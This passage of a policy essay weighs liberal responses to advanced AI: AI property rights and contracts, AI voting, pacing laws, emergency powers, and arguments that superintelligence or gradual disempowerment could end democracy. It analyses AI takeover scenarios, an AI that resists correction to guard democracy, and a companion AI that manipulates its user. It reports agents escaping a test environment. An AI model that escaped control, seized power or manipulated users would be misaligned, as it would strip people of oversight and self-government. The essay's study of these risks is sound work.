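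Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help much, because it already expects humans to shut it down. Granting it a right against arbitrary shutdown might help more. If humans still exploit the AI but leave it 1,500 and keep 3,500, the AI does better than the 1,000 it would get from war, and humans do better than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But this solution is fragile. If a lone attacker could win only 3,999, humans would have to give the AI at least 1,000 to keep it from fighting. That would leave them at most 2,999, less than they would get by leaving it alone, so the deal would collapse. The AI also has little reason to trust a right that requires humans to give something up every day, since they might later withdraw it.

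Contracts are different because both sides gain from them. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a buyer values some goods at 6 and can pay 3 for them, while the seller values them at 1. Without enforceable contracts, each side does best by cheating, so they don't trade and both end up with 1. If a court makes the cheater pay damages and costs, cheating yields 2 but an honest trade yields 3, so both keep their word.

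No court could enforce a promise by humans and AIs not to destroy each other, because the destroyed side could not sue. But courts could enforce billions of smaller deals, such as computing power in exchange for a cancer drug. An attack would end all future trade, which gives each side a reason not to attack. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that trade adds 300 a year to each side's peaceful payoff of 3,000. After seven years, each side's peaceful payoff would reach 5,100, more than the 5,000 from a successful surprise attack.

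In my example, though, a side that expects an attack does better by fighting, because it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. Trade gives both sides a reason to keep the peace if each trusts the other to keep it. Years of honoured contracts could build that trust. But wealth could also raise an AI's chances of winning a war, for instance by letting it buy servers that humans don't control.

Salib and Goldstein mainly have in mind AI of roughly human ability, with wide margins on both sides. They accept that an AI that could reliably overpower humanity might need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking. They think this point may come later than it seems, because of comparative advantage. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs him, because her time is worth more in the operating theatre. But an AI, unlike a surgeon, can be copied. If the energy and land that support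 one human worker could run an AI that produces much more, an AI employer would have little reason to hire the human.

In the AXRP podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi argues for letting AIs earn wages, refuse tasks and own stocks, land and bonds. He contrasts this with Salib and Goldstein's picture, in which AIs still want to employ humans for jobs like maintaining data centres. An AI that owned shares and land would have some reason to keep property secure even if it needed no human workers. That incentive protects people only if AIs can't secure their own property while taking everyone else's. Governments have often protected their citizens' property while seizing that of foreigners or minorities.

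### One AI, one vote

Elections are harder to adapt than markets. If AIs could vote, the owner of a data centre might be able to create a million new voters before the next election and control how they vote. People can't produce new voters that quickly, and parents have limited control over how their children vote.

Suppose ten million people vote and candidate A leads candidate B by 5.5 million to 4.5 million. If AIs can also vote and each one costs $100 in computing power to create, B's backers can erase the lead by spending $100 million more than A's backers on AI voters. If the cost falls to $1, they need to spend only $1 million more. In general, the extra money required is the human margin multiplied by the cost of an AI voter. As that cost approaches zero, the side that buys the most compute wins regardless of how people vote.

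Goldstein and Salib suggest several remedies. The law could deny votes to AIs that merely do what a particular person wants, since letting them vote would give that person extra votes. It could cap the share of votes that AIs cast, limit how many AIs anyone may create, or require some random variation in the political views of new ones. It could also require AI voters to have basic liberal values. Goldstein and Salib would put many of these rules in the constitution, much as the US Bill of Rights puts some decisions beyond ordinary majorities.

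A cap would also need to come with limits on how many AI voters any one owner could create. If AIs could cast 10% of all votes in the same election, they would have about 1.1 million votes. A single owner who controlled them all could give B 5.6 million votes and the victory, despite A's ten-point lead among humans.

Denying votes to obedient AIs would also require a test for independence, and owners would have a strong incentive to train their AIs to pass it. Requiring AI voters to hold liberal values would be awkward for liberals, because they don't require this of human voters. A government would do well to settle these rules before any AI can vote, since AIs with votes could help block them.

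Goldstein and Salib would rather give the vote to AIs with their own values than hand society over to a superintelligence, according to Forethought's notes on the interview. In a September guest post for Forethought's newsletter, *ForeWord* (2026), they also proposed a way to make those values more diverse. Each lab would train versions of its models on several constitutions, the documents that set out an AI's values, and divide its computing power between the versions. All versions might share some ground rules, such as obeying the law, being honest, accepting human correction and not causing mass destruction.

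This would only partly solve the problem that a billion agents built on one model don't provide a billion independent checks. Goldstein and Salib note that the versions could share much of their training, which makes the proposal affordable but means that a flaw from the shared stages could appear in all of them.

### Is the Industrial Revolution a fair precedent?

Goldstein and Salib compare today's pessimists to Karl Marx. Marx correctly saw that industry was pushing wages down and concentrating capital, but he wrongly predicted that capitalism would end in crisis. Property rights and contracts helped industry grow, and democratic governments built welfare states to support people whom growth left behind. Wages are now far higher than in Marx's time, inequality is lower and more people have political power. Nobody in the nineteenth century could have planned the details, which included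 jobs that no one could then imagine, such as ultrasound technician.

This is good evidence that a forecast of disaster can fail because institutions adapt, but the adaptation was slow. British wages lagged well behind output for much of the early nineteenth century, and most British workers could not vote. They gained power partly because factories needed their labour and governments needed their cooperation. Some countries that industrialised with weaker liberal institutions, including Germany and Japan, later became dictatorships. That supports Goldstein and Salib's belief that institutions matter, but it also shows that industrial growth doesn't reliably produce liberal institutions.

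The bigger difference is that fully automated machines would not need workers. In another episode of Forethought's podcast, the economist Phil Trammell discusses why Thomas Piketty's thesis of runaway inequality was probably wrong about the past but right about the future. In the past, new machines usually needed people to operate them, so investment tended to raise wages. Under full automation, owners could keep adding machines and growing their capital without raising anybody's pay.

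Goldstein and Salib would deal with inequality by taxing the rich and giving money to everyone else. In the Forethought interview, they treat it as a comparatively boring problem with a known solution. But redistribution works only if people whose labour is no longer needed can still make the owners of AI pay.

Goldstein and Salib make a more damaging concession in the interview than the one about voters' knowledge. They acknowledge that AI could make autocracy more competitive, because loyal AI officials and soldiers would free a ruler from needing a human winning coalition, the group whose support keeps a ruler in power. The workers Marx wrote about had an advantage here, because their governments couldn't run without people.

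### Whether satisfying preferences is enough

The welfare theorems measure people's welfare by how well their preferences are satisfied, and infer those preferences from their choices. Liberals have good reason to use this measure because it doesn't let officials decide what is good for everyone else. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that it has the same problem as Meta's auction of computing power, in which wealth counts as well as need. Redistribution can fix much of this problem.

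It can't fix preferences that the seller has created. The theorems take people's preferences as given, but an AI companion could learn to make its user lonelier and then sell her more of its company. She would be getting what she wanted at a price she was willing to pay, so the result could still be Pareto efficient. Goldstein and Salib accept that if welfare consists of pleasure, friendship or other objective goods, a market could be efficient while people's lives went badly. They also accept that the lock-in of bad values would be more worrying in that case.

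Liberals could also measure success by freedom. In *The Freedom of Future People*, Schmidt (2023) argues for a long-term liberalism that makes freedom a central goal and pays particular attention to how it will be distributed in the future. Freedom can diverge from preference satisfaction. A person whose AI supplier met all her wants but could cut her off at any time would score very well on preference satisfaction, even though she would be in much the same position as the slave with the kindly master.

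The choice of measure matters even more if AIs own property. Markets produce what buyers will pay for, so if AIs held most of the wealth, a perfectly efficient economy would mostly produce what AIs wanted. Whether that would be good depends on whether AIs have welfare and how it compares with ours. Goldstein and Salib leave both questions open and think the right voting rules also depend on the answers.

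## The case for pursuing liberal aims through new limits on AI and on power

Taxing the owners of AI, breaking up monopolies and capping machine votes all require a government that can enforce the rules but can still be voted out. Many liberals who share Goldstein and Salib's aims doubt that existing institutions will be enough to secure such a government. They want new limits, but disagree about whose power most needs limiting.

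### A share in decisions

Danielle Allen, a political theorist at Harvard, and her co-authors think AI policy has been too reactive and too attached to the status quo. In *A Roadmap for Governing AI* (2025), they propose "power-sharing liberalism", which restores positive liberties to liberal thought. Negative liberties, such as freedom of religion, protect people from interference. Positive liberties let people take part in governing, for example by voting or standing for office. If a benevolent AI ran a city perfectly and never interfered in anyone's private life, the residents would keep their negative liberties but lose the freedom to govern themselves. Under power-sharing liberalism, that is a serious loss.

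Allen and her co-authors want policy to advance human flourishing, which they think requires political stability and economic empowerment. They analyse six tasks that any system of AI governance has to perform and derive 17 recommendations, including very large investments in public goods, personnel and democracy. A government that took this advice might build a computing centre so that universities could avoid renting computing power from Meta, and hire engineers to test models instead of relying on the labs' own reports.

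Investment in democracy could mean paying for public deliberation. California runs a programme for this called Engaged California. Harvard's Ash Center, which co-published the roadmap, describes it as the first in the country run by a state. If Louisiana had held a similar deliberation on Meta's data centre, residents could have discussed the tax breaks before officials agreed to them.

Deliberation suits decisions that can wait. A town can spend six months discussing a data centre, but a lab that finds its model can design a pathogen can't wait for a citizens' assembly. Citizens with a real share of power might also use it against other liberal values, for example by voting to ban AI systems that criticise their religion. So power-sharing still needs rights that a majority can't vote away and somebody with the authority to act quickly.

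### Between a state too strong and one too weak

Whoever gets that authority may try to expand it. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, analyse this danger using the work of the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" where state and society are about equally powerful. Outside the corridor, the state is either too weak to keep order or protect anybody's rights, or strong enough to suppress all opposition. The corridor is narrow because officials and private groups both keep trying to gain power, and a new technology can suddenly help one of them more than the other.

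AI could push a society towards despotism by making surveillance much easier. Police mostly look at camera footage after somebody reports a crime, but a model could watch every camera all the time. Constant monitoring would also change how laws work in practice. In 2022, Tesla had to recall self-driving software that rolled through stop signs at empty junctions. The software had learned this from human drivers, who do it regularly and rarely get a ticket. If officials enforced every law that strictly against everyone, people would live under a much harsher legal system even though no legislature had changed the law.

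AI could also weaken the state by helping private groups hide from it or replace it. People could use AI to create false identities and financial structures too complex for officials to untangle, and billions of AI agents could generate more activity than any government can follow. Organisations run largely by AI might also serve people better than government agencies do, until citizens no longer see why they should obey the government.

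The two pressures needn't cancel out, because the same state could be too strong against some people and too weak against others. The tax office would see all the finances of a nurse with one salary and one bank account, while a fraud ring with a thousand false identities could escape its notice.

Bullock and colleagues recommend technical safeguards, meaningful human oversight of automated agencies, and regulation that adapts as AI changes. One safeguard is software that can analyse encrypted data. A benefits office could use it to confirm that an applicant earns less than the limit without learning what she earns. They also think a more capable state could be fairer. The US tax agency is unusually likely to audit low-paid workers who claim a particular tax credit, partly because their returns are simple enough for crude software to check. Better AI could examine the complicated returns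 of the rich.

Human oversight is the weakest of these recommendations. An official who must approve 500 AI decisions in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each, so he will probably approve nearly all of them. The problem with encryption is that it protects the fraud ring as well as the nurse. Bullock and colleagues suggest that the authorities might break through privacy protections in specific, well-defined circumstances. The nurse's level of protection would then depend on who decides when those circumstances have arisen.

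### A classical liberal's one exception

Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI in 2025, opposes almost all AI regulation. In *Before Leviathan Wakes*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he rejects pauses in AI development and laws on algorithmic discrimination, misinformation and addictive design. His one exception is for catastrophic risks, by which he means extremely damaging events that people cause by misusing AI, such as a cyberattack on hospitals and power plants.

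Part of his reasoning is economic. If a criminal used Anthropic's model to do $5 trillion of damage when the company was worth $800 billion, the victims could not recover most of their losses by suing. The company therefore has too little reason to prevent the attack. Suppose the chance of such an attack is 1 in 100, and a $20 billion safeguard would eliminate that risk. The safeguard would save society $50 billion in expected losses but save the company only $8 billion, so a company that cared only about profit wouldn't buy it.

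Ball also argues that national defence is a central reason for having a state at all. But he thinks the most important reason may be that, once security officials realise AI models can serve as weapons, they will get involved whatever libertarians say. They may also try to keep the best models for themselves, which Ball calls the ultimate dystopia. Libertarians who deny the risk will have little influence over how the state responds to it, so he wants them to define a limited role for the state in advance.

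He would create private institutions to stand between the government and the frontier labs. One could, for example, test a model for dangerous abilities and certify the result, which would reassure officials without giving them control of the model.

Events in 2026 support his prediction. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials' concerns delayed the full release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. According to *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026), AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation called his improvised crackdown worse than anything Biden had proposed.

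Private overseers have a mixed record, though. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave top ratings to bad mortgage bonds, and the banks that issued the bonds paid for those ratings. If labs could choose and pay their own certifiers, the most lenient certifier would get the most business.

The exact boundary of Ball's exception is also hard to defend. He excludes harm that an AI causes by pursuing its own goals, because he doubts that AI will want to kill or enslave anyone. But neither the victims of an escaped AI nor the victims of a criminal could collect $5 trillion, so his economic argument applies to both. Anyone who accepts that argument can exclude loss of control only by judging it very unlikely, and that judgment became harder to make after OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment.

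### Technologies that protect people from each other

Another group of liberals would try to change which technologies arrive first. Most inventions increase people's power over the world, including over each other, but some, like the lock, help people keep each other out. They argue that if AI is about to make power abundant, protection from other people's power will be scarce, so governments and donors should speed up the inventions that provide this protection. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, calls a version of this approach "d/acc", where the d can stand for defence, decentralisation or democracy.

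Vaccines are one example, because they can work against engineered viruses as well as natural ones. Public-key cryptography is another, because it lets two strangers exchange secrets over a public network without agreeing on a key beforehand.

Newer tools could help rival governments check on each other. Suppose two countries agree to limit the size of the models they train, but neither will let foreign inspectors into its data centres. They could jointly build an AI inspector that reads each country's training records, reports only whether that country kept to the limit, and then deletes everything it read. Both countries would get an answer without giving away any secrets, provided each could verify that the other hadn't tampered with the inspector. Tools like this would ease the trade-off between anarchy and autocracy. Elections also ease it, because people can more safely give power to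 a government they can dismiss.

Critics reply that defensive technology is too weak for this job. Encryption protects a message from an eavesdropper, but it doesn't help if the secret police threaten the sender until she hands over her password. She could try to hide that she has any secrets, but software that analyses her behaviour might detect that she does. Strong defences also protect people who do terrible things.

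AI can weaken the defences too. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), Anthropic disclosed on 30 November that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind encryption standards intended to last for decades. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers were alarmed enough to form an emergency review group.

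### The dispute over pace

If defences need time to catch up, AI developers could slow down. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that they were asking for a way to slow down later, not a slowdown now.

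The labs face a prisoner's dilemma like the one between humans and AIs in Salib and Goldstein's game. All of them might prefer a slower race, but no single lab can slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). By September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Later that month, the labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

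On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law to replace voluntary promises. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes its five parts:

- Labs would assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test models for risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release, or even a training run, that posed an unacceptable risk.
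- Outside evaluators would work inside each lab with roughly the access of an employee.
- A lab would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve future ones.
- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Amodei intends the waiting period to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement. VandeHei and Allen say it would last 60 to 90 days. A 60-day wait would allow at most six rounds of improvement a year and a 90-day wait four, compared with 26 under the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted voluntarily. But a wait doesn't limit how much a model improves in each round, and a lab could avoid it by building a series of models, each only slightly better than the last. The fifth part of the law could close that gap if regulators had a measure of capability that labs couldn't game.

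Amodei opposes stopping or pausing AI development, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks it can be built safely and bring great benefits. To protect America's lead during a slowdown, he would keep advanced chips from China, block its remote access to data centres and crack down on distillation.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets rules that serve its own interests. He argues that big labs can absorb the fixed costs of regulation, especially if their product is a single family of models, but that businesses building many small custom models can't. If every model needed a $5 million audit, a lab that spends $5 billion on one model would pay only 0.1% more, but a company with 40 small models would have to pay $200 million.

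Exempting all small models from regulation would avoid the damage Sacks predicts, but it would miss some of the danger. Amodei's outline concerns frontier models, whose developers can afford audits. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, because people can download them and customise them until few safeguards remain. A government could reduce both the damage and the danger by testing small models only for a few specific risks and paying for the tests itself.

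Exemptions don't fully answer Sacks, because an industry can also capture a regulator by writing its rules. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. On the right, Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside his company. Speed limits deserve particular suspicion, since competitors who agree to slow down together look much like a cartel. That is a good reason for a legislature to set any limits in public instead of letting the labs negotiate them.

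*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks has also asked why AI companies need the government's permission to slow down. They don't need it, and Anthropic has postponed training its next model from November to January. But Amodei argues that a single company that defects can put the public at risk, however careful the others are. Zuckerberg has already declined to join a coordinated slowdown.

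Congress had passed no such law by early December. The Massachusetts senate voted to require independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. The state's house left the requirement out of its version of the bill, and the two chambers have until 5 January to agree, according to Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*.

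### Restraint before anyone is harmed

Amodei's law would restrain labs that haven't harmed anyone. Liberal societies already do this in some cases. They forbid drunk driving even though most drunk drivers harm no one, and they make manufacturers show that an aircraft is safe before it carries passengers. In most other cases, liberals prefer to punish or compensate after the harm occurs, because that leaves harmless people alone. This approach fails in Ball's example, because no court can make a bankrupt company pay $5 trillion and no payment compensates the dead. So liberals have the most reason to act early when the harm would be enormous and irreversible.

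Republican theorists have a further reason to support such limits. A lab that decides alone whether its model is safe enough has uncontrolled power to endanger everyone else, even if it uses that power wisely. But an official who can block any model at will has the same kind of power over the labs.

Delay can also lead to deaths. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If AI would otherwise cure a disease that kills 600,000 people a year, about 150,000 more people would die if the cure came 90 days later. The delay would save as many lives on average if it reduced the chance of a catastrophe that kills a billion people by about 1 in 7,000. Nobody can measure a probability that small, so people who value lives equally can still disagree about whether to wait.

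When the probabilities are so uncertain, it matters greatly who bears the burden of proof. Once a waiting period ends, a lab may go ahead unless the government finds an unacceptable risk. VandeHei and Allen report that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a stricter proposal on the same day as Amodei. Their proposal would require labs to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold of intelligence, so a lab that couldn't would have to stop indefinitely. The waiting period fits the liberal presumption in favour of freedom better, but OpenAI's rule would protect people more if nobody finds a way to show that a model is safe.

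### Keeping emergency powers temporary

Lawmakers will not foresee every danger, and a government may have only days to respond to one they missed. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. Emergency powers let a government move faster, but they often outlast the emergency, and an expiry date does little to prevent this if the person who holds the power can extend it. In the United States, a national emergency expires after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have spent decades renewing the one that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979.

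The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a stricter rule in 2004. The legislature would have to approve emergency powers soon after the executive first used them, and then vote again every two months. Each renewal would need a larger majority, rising from 60% to 70% and then 80%, so a minority of just over a fifth could eventually end the emergency.

Emergency orders on AI would need similarly short time limits. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft federal bill that would block state AI laws for three years. That may be a reasonable period for deciding whether states or Congress should regulate AI, but it would be far too long for an emergency order. Even with a 90-day wait between rounds, a lab could run twelve rounds of AI self-improvement in three years.

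Amodei wants a well-defined process for blocking models, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". An emergency order could name one model and one danger, and lapse within days unless a judge upheld it. It should also let officials stop a model but not take it. Ball fears that security agencies will keep the best AI for themselves. They would have less reason to block a model if they couldn't then use it.

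Even Ackerman's rule wouldn't keep emergency powers temporary if the danger were permanent. A downloadable model that can help someone make a virus will still be able to do so next year, so legislators would have good reason to renew the emergency each time. They should deal with such a danger through ordinary legislation, which defines what officials may do and which a later majority can repeal. Emergency powers need to last only until the legislature has had time to pass such a law.

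## The case that superintelligence would remove what liberal societies depend on

Waiting periods and expiring emergency orders work only if a government can make the strongest AI company obey, and if voters can still make the government obey them. Two arguments suggest that superintelligence would end both kinds of control. The first is that whoever controls the best AI could have enough force to ignore courts, parliaments and armies. The second is that citizens could lose their bargaining power even without a coup. If governments listen to citizens because they need people's work, taxes and military service, they may stop listening once machines provide all of that.

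Either argument could be right without the other. In a world with ten equally strong AI companies, no single company could take over, but ordinary people might still lose their influence over all ten.

### Who could stop the owner of a superintelligence?

Michael Dickens, in *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, starts from the premises that liberal democracy relies on a balance of power in which no individual can do too much damage, and that whoever controls an artificial superintelligence (ASI) could defeat any opposition. He imagines that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, builds the first ASI and the head of the project decides to seize power. If the president sends soldiers to capture the data centres, the AI defeats them. If Congress orders the agency to hand over the system, the agency refuses, and Congress has even fewer ways to enforce its order than the president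 has. Elections might continue, but only "by the grace of whoever controls ASI".

Solving alignment doesn't prevent a coup, because an AI that does exactly what its controller wants is what makes one possible. Dickens thinks it makes little difference whether a democracy or a dictatorship builds the system first. He doesn't predict that every controller would seize power, but people who keep their rights only because one person leaves them alone are already subject to what republican theorists call domination.

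The second premise needs the most support. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes how the first project to reach superintelligence might quickly automate more than 99% of the economy, build its own army and disarm every other military without bloodshed. Forethought makes this conditional on a large enough intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, and on other powers failing to check the project in time.

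A lead that hardly matters when AI progress is slow could be decisive when it is fast. Suppose the leading lab is three months ahead of its nearest rival. If AI gets twice as capable every year, the leader's system is about 1.2 times as capable as the rival's. If capability doubles every month, the ratio is 8, and if it doubles every week, more than 8,000.

### Slow progress, or an AI that guards democracy

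Dickens allows that there are two ways to avoid this outcome. One is slow progress, which could work if, at every step, many different people control the current AI and the next generation is too weak to overpower all the copies of the current one.

How weak everyone else would be relative to the leading lab depends on that lab's share of the world's compute. Zuckerberg's plan to reserve most compute for people likewise depends on how compute is divided. A lab with 10% would pull ahead of everyone else combined once its new model got more than nine times as much out of each chip as theirs did. A lab with 25% would need only a little more than three times as much. Amodei's proposed waiting period would help keep each step in capability small, but it wouldn't distribute compute more widely.

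This arithmetic assumes that nine weak systems can match one that is nine times better. That may be roughly true of checking software for flaws, since more systems can check more code, but it isn't true of chess, where a hundred club players voting on every move would still lose to a grandmaster.

Dickens is skeptical of this route anyway. Frontier models need supercomputers that get more expensive with each generation, and developers have strong incentives not to share their models. Wide distribution also makes misuse and misalignment more dangerous, so he doubts it would be worth the risk. And the leading companies are trying to achieve recursive self-improvement, which would speed up progress.

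The other option is to build an AI that protects liberal democracy itself and refuses any order to violate people's civil liberties. The head of the DARPA project then couldn't use the superintelligence to carry out his coup. Dickens suggests the law might require developers to make their training process public, open it to audit and steer the AI towards valuing liberal democracy. Legislators would have to pass such a law while developers were still weak enough for it to bind them.

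This AI would have to be incorrigible about democracy, meaning that it would resist attempts to change how it protects democracy. Otherwise the plotter could retrain it. But then nobody could correct a mistake in its design either. If its designers had defined an attack on democracy as any reduction in the number of elected offices, the AI might forever stop two towns from merging their councils. One reader of Dickens's essay suggests having an obedient AI design the incorrigible one. That could help with the engineering, but people would then need to trust the obedient AI and whoever gave it orders.

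Dickens thinks liberal democracy is much better than totalitarianism, and so worth protecting, but probably not the best possible form of government. Even a perfectly designed AI that made it permanent would rule out anything better. Popper's account of elections offers a partial answer. The AI could protect only people's ability to remove their rulers and change the rules. A country could then replace its parliament with randomly chosen citizens and change back if that went badly, but it could never appoint a permanent guardian, however wise, even if everyone wanted one. Most liberals would accept that restriction. They would find it harder to agree on whether the protected "people" include AIs, which the designers would have to settle in advance.

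### Rival systems and the atomic bomb

Dickens's scenario has only one superintelligence. Some of his readers object that there may be many, and that they could police each other. Zuckerberg's report that competitors copy innovations within months supports this objection, as long as progress is slow enough that a developer months ahead has only slightly more capable AI.

Another reader compares superintelligence to the atomic bomb and points out that J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory that designed it, didn't take over the country. This reader expects officials to notice when a project is close to overwhelming power and step in before it gets there.

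It is encouraging that the United States did not use its four-year nuclear monopoly to rule the world. But to rule with the bomb, Oppenheimer would have needed crews to fly the aircraft, officers willing to give the order and a large civil service to govern afterwards. A superintelligence with enough robots could do all of those jobs. If American officials step in, they, rather than its developers, will control it. One reader who compared superintelligence to the bomb worries about this too, because more than 95% of the world's people aren't American and would have no say in what happened next.

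The existence of rivals is a better reply than the example of the atomic bomb, but rivalry mainly protects the rivals from each other. American nuclear weapons deterred the Soviet Union for decades, while Soviet citizens still had no free elections. If five governments each had a superintelligence, none might be able to conquer the others, but the people living under each government would still need some way to influence it.

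### What governments need from their citizens

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose that influence without anybody planning it. They think states and economies serve human interests both because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because they can't run without human work. The importance of human work is easy to miss because every society so far has depended on it.

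A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work benefits when those citizens are healthy and skilled. It can't treat its soldiers' families too badly, because the soldiers might refuse orders or let somebody else overthrow it. Officials and judges can also use their discretion when they apply its laws. AI could replace the workers, the soldiers and many of the officials, and make it easier for the state to stop protests before they start.

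Elections might continue after that, but Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass and even what existing law is. Citizens might need an AI's help to understand the rules they live under.

People may fail to stop this because each step is attractive. An army that waits for human decisions could lose to one that doesn't, and a ministry that automates its work saves money. Companies that grow rich from AI can also lobby against attempts to slow them down, as tobacco companies did for decades. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios and notes that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. A war or a law like Amodei's could interrupt that progress and give people time to protect their influence, but it wouldn't make governments need them again once progress resumed.

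### Oil states and AI states

A rentier state gets most of its income from a resource such as oil instead of from taxing what its people produce. It therefore gains little from educating them and doesn't need their consent to taxes. *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, predicts that states and companies living on income from AI will have similar incentives. A government that earns nothing from educated workers has less reason to pay for schools, even if parents still want human teachers. Drago and Laine expect the effect to be stronger than with oil, because oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop the rest of the economy, and because people still have to get it out of the ground.

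Smith and Waldner report in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that many studies associate oil with autocracy, weak bureaucracies, civil conflict and slow growth. But outcomes vary widely among resource-rich countries. Torvik points out in *Why do some resource-abundant countries succeed while others do not?* (2009) that Norway and Botswana have succeeded while Nigeria and Venezuela have not.

Drago and Laine quote a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had had the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat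 of revolt, as Oman's ruler did. But a ruler who shares the money out of fear can stop sharing it when AI makes surveillance good enough to remove that fear.

Goldstein and Salib reply that taxing AI is unlike owning oil. Hazem Beblawi, an economist who helped develop the theory of rentier states, applied it to countries that live on payments from abroad and need only a few people to collect them. A Gulf monarchy owns its oil, but a government that taxed privately owned AI would depend on the owners, who could refuse to pay or shut down production, much as workers can strike today. Redistribution would spread ownership, so the government would depend on more people. If a single company owned all the AI, voters could easily tax it heavily or seize it, because its owners would have few votes.

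But this gives bargaining power to the owners of AI, and only some citizens will be owners. A retired bus driver with no shares couldn't threaten to withhold taxes the way a billionaire with a large stake in an AI company could. The plan to seize the company also assumes that an election can still decide who commands the police, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes how AI companies might gain more bargaining power than governments. A government losing income tax would have to make a deal with the companies to replace the revenue, and in return they would gain influence over how it spent the money. They could punish an uncooperative country by cutting off its AI, which would work like a national strike. Carvalho also imagines a rich family that converts its car factory to make robots, which then grow the family's food and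 do its housework, leaving no sales or wages to tax. He regards this future as a catastrophic possibility, not the most likely outcome. If powerful AI were cheap enough for anyone to run, the companies would have less power, but the rich would still not need workers.

Beblawi's distinction could also support the comparison with oil. If American companies sold AI to the whole world and needed few staff, much of the money would come from abroad, as it does for an oil exporter. But Carvalho expects the countries that bought the AI to struggle to tax the companies' profits at all, because the companies could shift those profits to tax havens.

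Goldstein and Salib cite Norway as a country whose government owns a large share of a valuable resource and still answers to voters. About 30% of its government's revenue comes from oil, and its oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine reply that Norway already had a stable democracy and honest officials when it found oil. They cite research which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those already fairly democratic did not. Although this is bad news for dictatorships, it should reassure today's democracies, which will also have had elections and courts long before AI does most of the work.

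Norway is only a partial test, however, because Norwegians still staff the hospitals, the tax office and the army, and the government gets about 70% of its revenue from sources other than oil. Citizens' work has never become worthless in any country, so no democracy has yet had to survive that.

### Why governments gave people the vote

The argument from bargaining power relies on a view of history that scholars dispute, as Moritz von Knebel found in *Tearing at the Seams?* (2026), a review of research on why democracies arose and lasted. One explanation is that governments needed mass armies. European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars, when leaders were asking ordinary people to fight and pay higher taxes. Another explanation is that industry needed educated workers, who could then demand more.

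Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolution was the main cause of democracy. Countries where more citizens own guns are not noticeably more democratic, and Libya's fairly well-armed population still needed NATO aircraft to bring down Muammar Gaddafi. But gun ownership is an incomplete test, because strikes and unarmed crowds have also brought down governments. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* stresses that industry gathered workers in cities, where they could organise more easily, but accepts that there is no agreed theory of what caused democracy.

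It may not matter much for predictions about AI which of these explanations is right, because full automation would reduce the need for soldiers, taxpayers and workers and make strikes pointless. Democracy would be safer, however, if it spread mainly because people came to believe in it. Drago and Laine accept that Enlightenment ideas played a part, but they expect incentives to outweigh ideas in the long run.

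People can have power without being useful, as pensioners do. Most pensioners neither work nor fight, but rich democracies spend a great deal on them, partly because they vote in large numbers. Their votes count because other people carry out the results of elections. If the clerks and soldiers who do this were replaced by machines under one person's control, pensioners would be as vulnerable as everyone else.

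### The number of people a ruler has to please

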